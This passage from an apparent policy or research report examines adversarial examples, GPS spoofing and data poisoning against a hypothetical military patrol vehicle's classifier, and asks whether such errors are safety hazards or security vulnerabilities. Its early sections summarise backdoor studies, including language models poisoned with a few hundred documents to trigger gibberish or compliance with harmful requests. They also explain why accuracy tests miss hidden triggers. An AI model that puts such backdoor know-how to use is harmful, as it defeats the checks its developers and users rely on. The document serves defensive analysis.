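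*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning (2026)* compares wrong labels and backdoors on standard sets of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. Wrong labels visibly reduced accuracy. Backdoor triggers produced the attacker's label in 97% to 100% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary clothing pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. That largest drop occurred in a simple model with a fifth of its training data poisoned.

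An accuracy test misses a backdoor because it measures average performance on pictures that almost never contain the trigger. If one of 10,000 test pictures contains the trigger and the model fails on it, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. Adding more test pictures of the same kind doesn't help. To find the backdoor, testers would have to know the trigger, guess it or look for traces of it in the model or data, and the opponent can choose a trigger no tester would think of.

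Several recent studies have examined how much training data an attacker must control. Researchers used to express this as a share of the training set, which suggested that poisoning would become impractical as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and the team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish.

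The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoored models wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a trigger that switched the model from English to German and with one that made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

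Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but it does not support the specific number. *SilentCall (2026)* reports 161 training runs on a language model that operates other software. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Having too few clean examples hurt the attacker, because the model then misbehaved without the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

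*Phantasia (2026)* is closer to the patrol vehicle case because it concerns models that interpret images. With 1,000 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded in 73% of cases when the model answered questions about images, but in only 20% when it wrote captions. Tripling the number of samples hardly changed either figure. The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs evidently depends on the task, the model and what counts as success, so 250 cannot serve as a safety threshold for a weapon's classifier.

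It would also be wrong to rely on a large data set to dilute poisoned pictures. But a reviewer may have a better chance of noticing them in military data. Several hundred would be easy to overlook in a collection taken from the web, but they might make up a large share of a program's pictures of one rare vehicle.

Strom tried to compare evasion and poisoning directly. In 10,000 trials on simulated data, he measured how far an attacker would have to move a single point to make a simple classifier mislabel a chosen target. On average, a training point (poisoning) had to move 164.9 times as far as the target itself (evasion). The poisoned classifiers also retained only 77.5% of their earlier accuracy, so a defender would probably have noticed.

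The ratio is weak evidence about modern image classifiers, because Strom's data had two clusters in two dimensions and his attacker could alter only one training point, whereas a backdoor spreads small changes over many examples. The study does show that a fair comparison requires a common measure of effort and an attacker who could use either method. Strom's example was a French proposal for recognizing military vehicles. If the developers trained their system on public photographs, an opponent could plant altered photographs for them to collect, or wait and alter the vehicles.

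### How an opponent could reach the data

The first of those routes can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action (2026)*, a survey of attacks on generative models, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of a set of 400 million web images, or about 40,000 images, at about $60. Such sets are often lists of web addresses rather than stored pictures, so someone who takes over an abandoned address can change what later users download. A military program that photographs its own vehicles and stores the files avoids this problem, unless it starts from a model that somebody else trained on web images.

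In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) adds insiders, labeling contractors and shared model repositories to the possible routes for poisoning data. He argues that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", citing four main cases. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly taught it to behave badly. In 2023, work on Wikipedia and a large image collection showed how small changes to public sources can enter training data. The Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated content where language models may absorb it. A 2018 study showed that altering medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

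None of these cases involves a weapon. Tay was a real incident, but its users corrupted it openly and Microsoft could see the result. The warfarin case and the work on the image collection were research exercises. The Pravda network's planted content is easier to document than its effect on any particular model. The cases show that these routes of attack exist, but not whether an opponent has used one against a military classifier. A successful backdoor would show few signs until its trigger appeared.

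### Simpler means

Much of the doubt about adversarial examples is about whether attackers would use them. Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. An intruder inside a military network can probably do more harm by other means than by slightly altering its images, although a subtle change may let the intruder stay undetected for longer.

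RAND's audio experiments support this doubt. Zhang and colleagues tried to disguise recorded speakers of Mandarin from a program that had identified them with 82% accuracy. A sophisticated attack, which adds almost inaudible noise calculated from a speech model, reduced accuracy to 70%. Adding plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate, which anyone with audio software can do, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech. It made one such program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

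Attackers can also use ordinary hacking. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape (2025)* cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who argue that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, likewise treats strong cybersecurity as the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. This is sensible advice for preventing data poisoning and model theft, but cybersecurity would not stop someone from physically altering what a sensor sees, for example by painting a truck.

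In the clearest field case, the method was crude. Satellite photographs from 2023 showed car tires covering the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tires were protection against small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said they were meant to confuse image matching, in which a missile compares what its camera sees with stored pictures of the target. Her explanation is an American official's judgment rather than a Russian account, and there is no good public evidence of whether the tires ever made a missile miss.

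Another often-repeated case comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI. He describes a US test in which eight Marines tried to approach a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. Some somersaulted toward it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Scharre heard this from an official involved in the project, and there is no published data to support it. The anecdote is plausible, though, because the robot had learned what walking people look like and the Marines didn't look like that.

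Neither the tires nor the box required calculating a gradient. Such crude methods may also be more dangerous to the patrol vehicle than a calculated pattern if they deceive the operator as well as the classifier, as enemy markings could. A pattern that means nothing to a human leaves the friendly vehicle recognizable on the screen, so an alert operator might still stop the gun.

### DARPA's research on attack and defense

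The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has studied the problem first from the defender's side and then from the attacker's. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program began around 2020 and paid for research on defenses and for shared software that developers could use to test models against known attacks. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams. Common tests were useful because researchers had often announced defenses that others soon broke, but the tests did not show what an opponent could achieve on a battlefield.

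That is the purpose of a later program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), for which DARPA sought proposals in 2025. In its program description, DARPA said that researchers had tested patches, poisoning and model theft under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. It concluded that the operational risks remain largely unknown. This admission is notable because DARPA has good access to military research, though its public statements may not reflect classified results.

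SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the test platforms include an off-road ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team has to consider effects on several sensors, and the amount of information it receives about the target varies between tests. This variation should show how much secrecy helps protect a system outside RAND's set of small images. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month first stage for planning, then a nine-month stage with four exercises and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

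The program also covers combinations of attacks. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that the military had not fully explored how an adversary could combine methods to cause real harm. Against the patrol vehicle, an opponent might steal the classifier through a cyberattack, design a pattern that fools the stolen copy, and then broadcast a false position so that the software treats an enemy as likely. Testing each step separately would underestimate such an attack if each step makes the next one easier.

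RAND recommends that defenders combine sensors so that an opponent has to deceive several at once. A printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar. But extra sensors help only if the software combines their data well. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It carried a camera, radar and lidar, but its software failed to recognize the danger in time, partly because it discarded the pedestrian's movement history each time it reclassified her.

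### Timing, access and traces

Attacks on inputs, sensors and training data differ in when the opponent has to act, what the opponent needs access to, and what the defender could notice.

| Manipulation | Time of attack | Access needed | What a defender could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | During use or shortly before | The object in view or its surroundings; knowledge of the model helps, but a substitute model may be enough | An odd pattern, labels that change from frame to frame, or sensors that disagree |
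| Spoofing | During use, while the false signal lasts | A transmitter within range; no access to the weapon or its model | A sudden jump in position or signal strength, or a conflict with other navigation sensors |
| Data poisoning | Before or during training, possibly years before use | A public data source, a supplier, a labeling contractor or an insider | Lower test accuracy if the damage is general; almost normal accuracy if it is a backdoor |

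Traces of manipulation last for different lengths of time. Paint may survive on the wreck of the friendly vehicle, and investigators can photograph it and retest the classifier on the images. A false navigation signal disappears when the opponent switches off the transmitter, and it may leave only a wrong position in a log unless the receiver recorded the raw signals. Poisoned pictures can stay in an archive for years, but investigators can examine them only if the program kept the exact data it used to train that version of the model.

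## Whether an error caused by an opponent is a safety hazard

The field evidence on painted patterns is thin, but a safety analysis covers accidents that could happen as well as those that have. The argument for including hostile manipulation in that analysis has four steps:

1. A hazard is a condition, not an event.
2. A model's sensitivity to certain inputs exists before any opponent acts.
3. That condition can lead to deaths that the weapon's operator does not intend.
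4. An opponent who exploits it is therefore a causal factor, and the hazard belongs in the safety analysis.

The argument works for a weapon that shoots the wrong people, although the claim about timing needs a slight change to cover poisoned data. It works less well when an opponent merely gets a weapon to waste its ammunition.

### The condition and the gun

The first step follows almost directly from the wording of MIL-STD-882E, which defines a hazard as a condition. Sensitivity to odd patterns is too general to count as a hazard by itself, because every image classifier has it, including one that sorts holiday photographs. The hazard therefore has to include the gun. The condition is then a weapon that may fire on a friendly vehicle because the classifier's label for that vehicle depends on details that an outsider can change.

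*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in several road-vehicle standards. ISO 26262 ties a hazard to malfunctioning behavior, which suits a broken sensor better than a classifier that runs as built and still gives the wrong label. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, such as a technical limit that produces dangerous behavior under a triggering condition. In the patrol vehicle case, the classifier's sensitivity is the insufficiency and the paint is the trigger. Neither standard binds a weapon program, but ISO 21448 shows that safety engineers can work with a weakness that has no effect until a particular input triggers it.

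### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that a model trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see and that a small change can reverse. Their work is the best-known evidence that this sensitivity exists before an attack.

In their framework, a feature f turns a picture x into a number. Let the correct label y be +1 for "enemy" and −1 for "friendly". The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

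average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets only the usefulness condition is predictive but fragile. The outline of a turret might meet both conditions, while a faint texture in the paint might be useful but fragile. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

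To test whether models rely on fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the picture slightly until a trained model chose that class, and relabeled the picture to match. To a person, nearly all the new labels would look like mistakes, such as a dog labeled "ship". Yet a new model trained on this set correctly labeled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% for normal training and about 10% for guessing. With a set of larger photographs, the new model reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

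A little visible information may have contributed to those results. In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so that every dog picture, for example, got the same wrong label. Relying on the visible parts of the pictures would then have lowered the score. The fresh models still got 43.7% and 64.4% right, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

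On this account, the weakness comes from the training data and the choice to train for accuracy. A weapon program selects the data and makes that choice long before an opponent sees the vehicle.

### Later challenges

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that fragile features were of little use to models trained in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard the features as shortcuts tied to a training method. This is a fair criticism of the word "features", but an ordinarily trained classifier still has these shortcuts when an army deploys it.

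Some adversarial examples do not seem to use predictive features at all. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a model from different random starting points and checked whether adversarial examples made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. An example that affected only the original exploited a blind spot in one particular set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug. About 40% of successful examples barely affected the copies when the attacker could shift each pixel value by at most 3 of its 255 steps, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8 steps.

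Adversarial bugs may matter less outdoors, where a camera on a moving vehicle constantly alters the image. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made examples that did not transfer from the original model to its copies, then applied similar alterations in the form of random flips, crops, rotations and color changes. The original model went back to the correct label in about 86% of cases.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), two researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, see no consensus on what causes adversarial examples and propose another mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A model may store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change many overlapping features slightly to disturb the one that matters. In experiments on small artificial models, models with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training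 against attacks reduced both overlap and vulnerability.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine this with the account based on fragile features. Elimadi gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 that were 30 times weaker, then trained it against attacks. The model dropped exactly the 70 weak features, but this is less striking given how much weaker they were made.

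These researchers disagree about why the weakness exists, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed that fragile features might not be the only cause. But they all agree that the weakness is in the trained model before anyone attacks, and the argument depends only on that.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses an artificial image task in which the true boundary between the classes is known. Ordinary test errors lay near that boundary, on pictures that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only images that the task might really produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary ones. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links adversarial examples to the mistakes that models make on randomly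 disturbed pictures.

If Kindermans and Staats's finding also holds for weapon classifiers, mud exposes largely different errors from paint calculated to fool the classifier. Safety tests that used only mud would then miss errors that only an opponent would look for. Existing tests may therefore not cover hostile manipulation, which is a reason to add the opponent to the list of causal factors.

The weakness has persisted as models have improved. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares eleven detectors and vision-language models under adversarial patch attacks. The models' failure rates ranged from 9.2% to 78.3% and depended more on the individual model than on its type. A program could therefore measure how sensitive several candidate models are to these attacks and choose among them without knowing anything about a particular enemy.

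### Spoofed signals and poisoned data

The claim that the condition exists before the opponent acts also applies to spoofing, because a receiver that accepts unauthenticated signals has that weakness before anyone transmits a false signal.

A backdoor is different, because it does not exist until an opponent alters the training data. To cover backdoors, the argument should rest on the condition existing before the mishap, whoever created it. By the time the patrol vehicle reaches a unit, a backdoor is as much a part of the vehicle as a badly welded joint. A safety engineer would record the bad weld without first asking whether the welder was careless or a saboteur.

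One could also point to a training process that accepts pictures without checking where they came from. That condition exists before the opponent acts, and the program can correct it.

### Which attacks are realistic

The argument is only that the condition *can* lead to unintended deaths. A skeptic may reply that almost anything can, and that researchers have mostly studied attacks nobody would carry out.

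Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make a detailed version of this criticism. In most of the work they surveyed, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

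- The change must be undetectable.
- The change may be visible, but the original content must survive.
- The attacker may present anything that does not look suspicious.
- The attacker may present anything that carries some required content, as a spam email carries an advertisement.
- The attacker may present anything at all.

The agent in the repair yard mainly has to avoid suspicion. Mechanics and crew will see the paint, so it has to look like something an army might put on a truck. An enemy who disguises its own vehicles has even more freedom. A safety analysis that considered only invisible changes would therefore miss both kinds of attack.

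This criticism makes many laboratory results less relevant to weapons, but unintended deaths are no less possible, because an attacker with more freedom has more ways to produce a wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that designers must handle similar failures that nobody caused on purpose, such as when a stop sign blows over in the wind or someone wears a shirt with a road sign printed on it. They conclude that the mistakes an attacker finds by optimization "are still just errors", and that developers should remove them if they can.

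Many of the defenses in the survey, however, increased errors on ordinary pictures, and Gilmer and colleagues advise engineers to assume that this makes a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, took a different view in the same paper. He argued that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and that the number of possible errors is usually irrelevant.

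The patrol vehicle's engineers would have to take both views seriously, because retraining the classifier to resist paint might make it worse at handling mud. If safety engineers count only deaths from errors caused by mud, and security engineers count only deaths from errors caused by paint, neither group can tell whether the retraining saves lives overall.

### Objections to listing the opponent as a causal factor

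Green includes adversarial attacks in his list of causal factors. He also counts compromise by an adversary as a failure of an AI system, along with wrong and uncertain predictions. His examples of mishaps are a crash, a malfunction and an explosion. Engineers have raised, or could raise, several objections to this approach.

One objection to treating such an error as a safety hazard is that safety engineers lack threat intelligence. They know how often brake lines corrode, but not whether an enemy has a program to paint patterns that fool a classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this objection some support. It recommends that researchers always state a threat model, meaning their assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, even if they are not studying security. Without those assumptions, nobody could disprove a claim of robustness, such as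 a safety engineer's statement that the classifier "resists manipulation".

Engineers can record a hazard and grade its severity without intelligence about the enemy, because the death of a friendly crew is equally severe whatever the enemy's budget. To test a remedy, they can write down an assumption about the attack, such as that paint covers at most a tenth of the vehicle, and ask security colleagues whether it is reasonable.

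Engineers choosing between models sometimes need to know only whether attacks are more frequent than a certain threshold. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one hardened model was less accurate than an unprotected model on ordinary pictures but did better under attack. The hardened model was the better choice only if attackers using one particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time. An engineer who cannot estimate that share can still calculate the threshold and ask an intelligence officer whether the true figure is likely to be above or below it.

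Another objection is that convention has already settled the matter. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, report that engineering guidelines class natural disturbances as safety hazards and adversarial ones as security hazards, because an adversary exploits a weakness on purpose. Under that rule, the mud is a safety hazard, but the paint is a security hazard.

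Mohseni and colleagues do not apply the rule strictly in their survey of 300 papers. They count training against attacks and detecting attacks as safety strategies, "regardless of the role of the adversary". Their survey covers algorithms rather than whole systems, so it is weak evidence about who should do the work in a weapon program. Still, it suggests that dividing errors by cause is hard to maintain once engineers start choosing remedies. A convention can decide which office keeps the record, but it does not change how likely the gun is to fire at a painted truck.

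The definition of a safety hazard can include harm done by an army's own misled weapon without including harm done by the enemy's weapons. This distinction answers the most serious objection, which is that enemy action is normal in war, so including it would make every combat loss a mishap.

### Braun and colleagues' categories of risk

A recent proposal helps to draw that line. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, bring ideas from automated driving to the safety of defense systems. Their example is an air defense system that fires missiles at airborne attackers from a site among civilians. They divide the risks into three categories:

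| Category | Example | How to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm caused by the system | Debris from an interception falls on a house | Developers reduce it to a tolerable level, as for a civilian product |
| Intended harm caused by the system | The missile destroys the attacker | Military decisions and the laws of war govern it |
| Harm from external threats | The attacker gets through and destroys its target | The defense system exists to reduce it |

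When an enemy shell destroys a truck, the loss falls under external threats and need not enter the hazard tracking system. The deaths of a friendly crew killed by the patrol vehicle seem to fall under unintended harm, since the army's own gun killed them and nobody in the army wanted that. Braun and colleagues support this classification by interpreting a mishap under MIL-STD-882E as harm that the designers and operators do not intend.

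They also compare what happens with and without the system. Without the patrol vehicle, the shell would still hit the truck, but the friendly crew would survive. This comparison is useful but too broad to be the only test. An air defense site can attract an attack that kills people nearby, and those deaths would not happen without the site either. A death should count as a safety matter only if the weapon's own function also caused the harm.

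Braun and colleagues consider it "mandatory to include malicious action, both physically and digitally" in safety engineering. Yet they do not classify cyber threats as external threats, because an air defense system is not meant to counter them. The two positions are compatible, since the category of external threats covers only those the weapon exists to defeat.

Their three categories leave no obvious place for a cyberattack, though. Suppose an intruder makes the launcher fire at an airliner. This is not an external threat in their sense. It looks like unintended harm caused by the system, but they also write that the risk from a cyberattack cannot be attributed to the system.

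Braun and colleagues distinguish between the cause of a risk and its context, which makes an attacker hard to classify. The attacker may be the cause, because the risk would not exist otherwise. Or the attacker may be part of the context in which the weapon causes the risk, because the weapon's designers can partly control what happens. Braun and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the viewpoint of whoever makes it. For a hazard analysis, treating the attacker as context is more useful because it directs attention to what engineers can change. It also classifies both the hijacked launcher and the deceived gun as unintended harm.

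### Four tests and some hard cases

There are at least four tests for whether an error is a safety hazard. Under a test of cause, it is a hazard if it arose without an opponent; under a test of intent, if nobody meant to do harm; under a test of victims, if the people hurt were friendly troops or civilians; and under a test of consequence, if the weapon's own function did harm that its side did not want. The table shows the result of each test.

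| Case | Cause | Intent | Victim | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A natural marking makes the gun fire on a friendly crew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An opponent's patch makes the gun fire on friendly troops or civilians | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An opponent's patch makes the gun destroy an empty friendly truck | No | No | No | Yes |
| A decoy draws a missile into an empty field | No | No | No | No |
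| Mislabeled data of unknown origin makes the gun fire on a friendly crew | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

Suppose mud dries on a friendly truck in streaks that the classifier has learned to associate with enemy camouflage, and the classifier mistakes the truck for an enemy vehicle. No opponent is involved, and the error counts as a safety hazard under all four tests. An opponent then films the mistake and paints the same streaks on a clean truck. The camera records much the same picture, but under a test of cause this second error is not a safety hazard, because an opponent caused it.

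The opponent might not need paint. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an input that the model already gets wrong. An opponent who knew about the mud could block the dry road so that friendly trucks had to cross the wet field. A test of cause would then have no clear answer, because both natural mud and a hostile plan would have contributed to the error.

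Koopman and Widen describe a civilian accident similar in structure to a case in which an adversarial patch redirects fire. A car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but also struck the pedestrian. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Another driver had started the sequence, but the robotaxi did the dragging, and its developers could have prevented that. In their proposed definition of a loss, they write that "Allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred."

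A weapon program could not adopt that definition unchanged, because it counts any death as a loss, including the death of an enemy the weapon was meant to kill. The test of consequence therefore has to keep one question about intent, namely what the weapon's own side wanted. Engineers can answer that question at the design stage from the weapon's requirements and rules of use.

A test based on who the victims are gives the same answer when friendly troops or civilians die, but it is too narrow. It leaves out the empty truck, although MIL-STD-882E counts lost equipment as harm. It would also leave out an enemy soldier who has surrendered, whom the army does not want to shoot.

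If a missile destroys a plywood decoy tank in an empty field, the mission has failed, but no mishap has occurred. The army has lost the benefit of the shot, but the missile doesn't count as lost equipment because a successful shot would have used it up too. The same holds if an air defense crew fires its last interceptor at a decoy and a real missile then gets through. The enemy's weapon kills the people below, so in Braun and colleagues' terms the harm comes from an external threat.

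A decoy becomes a matter for safety analysis if it stands beside an inhabited house, because the army's own missile could then kill the residents. Engineers designing the missile do not know where an enemy will put its decoys, so they should at least consider this case.

When a gun's model is trained on mislabeled data, investigators cannot use tests of cause and intent to classify the error until they find out who mislabeled the data and why, which they may never do. They can apply the test of consequence without knowing this, because the gun is equally dangerous whether the mislabeling was accidental or deliberate.

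Motive still affects the remedy. If a tired contractor made the mistakes, correcting the labels and retraining the model may be enough. If an opponent made them, the program also has to search for other altered pictures, look for a hidden trigger and find out who had access to the data. Engineers can record the hazard and keep the gun out of service on the day someone notices the wrong labels, and leave motive to the investigation.

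## Whether it is a security vulnerability or ordinary enemy deception

Safety engineers can record the patrol vehicle's wrong label as a hazard, and security engineers also have grounds to treat the classifier's weakness as a vulnerability, because their definitions are broad enough to cover poisoned data, false signals and paint. Their usual tools are narrower than those definitions. Controlling access, authenticating signals and repairing faulty code work best against poisoning and worst against a painted pattern, which looks more like the camouflage and decoys that armies used long before they had software.

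### From a 1989 standard to program protection

In 1989 the Department of Defense issued a military standard for system security engineering, MIL-STD-1785, *System Security Engineering Program Management Requirements*. In 1995 it canceled the standard in favor of a handbook with the same title, which is still active. Military handbooks give guidance and do not bind contractors as a standard can. Three engineers at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, complained in *Developing Requirements for Secure System Function* (McEvilley, Allway and Lim, 2017) that security had no equivalent of MIL-STD-882E.

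Under the handbook's general requirements, contractors study threats and vulnerabilities from a program's first phase, then address them through design changes and risk management. An engineer could therefore ask how paint might affect the patrol vehicle's classifier before anyone trained it. The handbook's definition of the discipline, which the Defense Acquisition University still uses, does not limit it to computers or intruders.

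*Security Vulnerability Analysis*, which describes a document that contractors prepare, calls for a tree of possible threats, reasons for rejecting any of them, and the probability that an adversary achieves each objective. The contractor also assesses vulnerabilities in information, personnel, industrial, operations, communications, physical, computer and product security, and in TEMPEST, the leakage of information through stray emissions from equipment. An agent in the repair yard is a matter for physical and personnel security, and a labeling contractor for industrial security. An enemy that paints its own truck at its own base fits none of these areas well, although someone could stretch "product security" to include the classifier's response.

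By 2009 the Defense Department was mainly worried about suppliers and networks. In *System Security Engineering*, Baldwin (2009), a Pentagon systems engineering official, described two routes for an attacker: gaining control through the supply chain, or exploiting vulnerabilities remotely. The vulnerabilities included deliberately implanted back doors and "fragile code" that nobody had sabotaged. She defined system assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether someone put them there on purpose or by mistake. That definition covers both a backdoor and a classifier's natural sensitivity to odd patterns, and no current image classifier is likely to meet its standard.

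DoD's *Program Protection and System Security Engineering* describes the department's later practice, program protection, as covering risks from "design vulnerability" as well as from foreign collection, the supply chain and battlefield loss. But a 2014 DoD briefing listed malicious insertion alongside quality escapes (defects that pass inspection) and reliability failures, and stated that program protection focuses on malicious actors. Mislabeled training pictures are a malicious insertion if an opponent mislabeled them, but if a contractor did so by mistake they are a quality escape, which the security staff could reasonably pass to someone else.

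McEvilley and colleagues proposed a definition that would avoid this sorting. Adapted from NASA's safety handbook, it defines security as freedom from conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. Under this definition, mud would be a security matter too. They also distinguished the security of a system's intended function, the protective functions built into it, and the security of data and other assets used during its life. Paint threatens the intended function, a false signal tests a protective function, and poisoning corrupts an asset. Security engineers have the most practice with protective functions and assets. McEvilley and colleagues saw the habit of viewing weapons in information technology terms as an obstacle.

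### Does integrity belong to the data or the output?

Security specialists usually classify attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity, or availability. Confidentiality means information stays with those entitled to it. Integrity means nobody has made unauthorized changes, and availability means a system works when its users need it.

Poisoning is clearly a breach of integrity when someone alters pictures in the program's own archive. Access controls, records of each picture's origin and cryptographic checks that a file hasn't changed help. It is less clearly a breach when an opponent publishes altered photographs and the program downloads them, because the opponent has changed only its own property. A cryptographic check would only confirm that the program still has the file it received. This is still a supply chain failure, because the program accepted material from a source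 it had no reason to trust. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker alters pictures but does not control their labels, so a reviewer who looked only for wrong labels would find none.

Whether spoofing is a security failure depends on what the receiver should have checked. If the patrol vehicle is required to use encrypted military signals and its receiver accepts a civilian one, a protection has failed and engineers can fix it. If the designers chose an ordinary civilian receiver, the receiver worked as designed, and the mistake was letting a gun depend on it. Authentication does not prevent all spoofing, because an opponent can record genuine satellite signals and rebroadcast them after a short delay. The receiver then gets authentic messages but calculates a false position.

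Paint that fools a classifier is harder to categorize as a security vulnerability or ordinary deception. The camera takes an accurate picture, nobody alters the file, and the software runs as written, so if integrity is a property of data, it has not been breached. An agent who sneaks into the repair yard to apply the paint violates physical security, but guarding the yard does not fix the classifier's weakness. An enemy that paints its own trucks does not violate even physical security.

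Vassilev and colleagues reach the opposite result because they define an integrity violation by the system's output. They count any deliberate interference that makes a system fail its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the adversary. This definition covers both paint and poisoning, and it suits a weapon better because the gun acts on the label, not the picture. But it also covers a plywood tank. Their examples of real-world attacks include people who wore masks or wigs to deceive a face recognition service used for unemployment claims. The service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some of them with masks. A wig is a disguise, so their definition cannot be used to separate an attack on a model from ordinary deception.

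Older definitions have a different problem when applied to weapons. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021), by Xiong, Buffett and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council, follows a scheme first developed for intrusion detectors. Under this scheme, an attacker violates integrity by causing false negatives, as when spam gets past a filter, and availability by causing so many false positives that the system becomes useless. If the patrol vehicle's classifier is a detector of enemies, an enemy truck labeled "friendly" is a false negative. But the friendly crew dies because the classifier labels them "enemy" once, and a single false positive fits neither category. A single false alarm from an intrusion detector wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time, so the scheme's designers had little reason to provide for it.

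Winder, Jubinski and colleagues at MITRE (2021), in *Odyssey*, make the most direct case for treating all of this as ordinary security. They start from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of software weakness. They argue that the many types of weakness have only a few consequences, and that attacks on machine learning have the same consequences as attacks on other software. They classify the consequences of poisoning as "modify data" and sometimes unreliable execution. They classify the consequence of evasion, which means altering inputs to a finished model, as "hide activities". Where the model guards something, evasion can also let an intruder bypass protection, gain privileges or run unauthorized commands.

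Winder and colleagues include attacks that involve no break-in. In one of their examples, Tumblr users got adult pictures past an automatic filter by adding innocuous content. An enemy that disguises its tanks is doing much the same, and "hide activities" describes it well. The painted friendly truck is a worse fit, because nobody is hiding and the classifier is not guarding anything the opponent wants to enter. The nearest consequence is "assume identity", but there the attacker takes on a false identity to gain something, whereas here the opponent forces one on the victim. "Unreliable execution" would fit by definition, since the software no longer works as expected, but it is so general that it would put a mistaken shot in the same category as a frozen screen. Their list is a reasonable guide to who might recognize an attack, but it is of little use for judging how much the attack matters,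 because Winder and colleagues deliberately leave risk aside.

### Cataloging and patching a model's weakness

When a researcher reports a software flaw, it receives a number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score of up to 10. The vendor then issues a patch, and users can scan their machines for the unpatched version.

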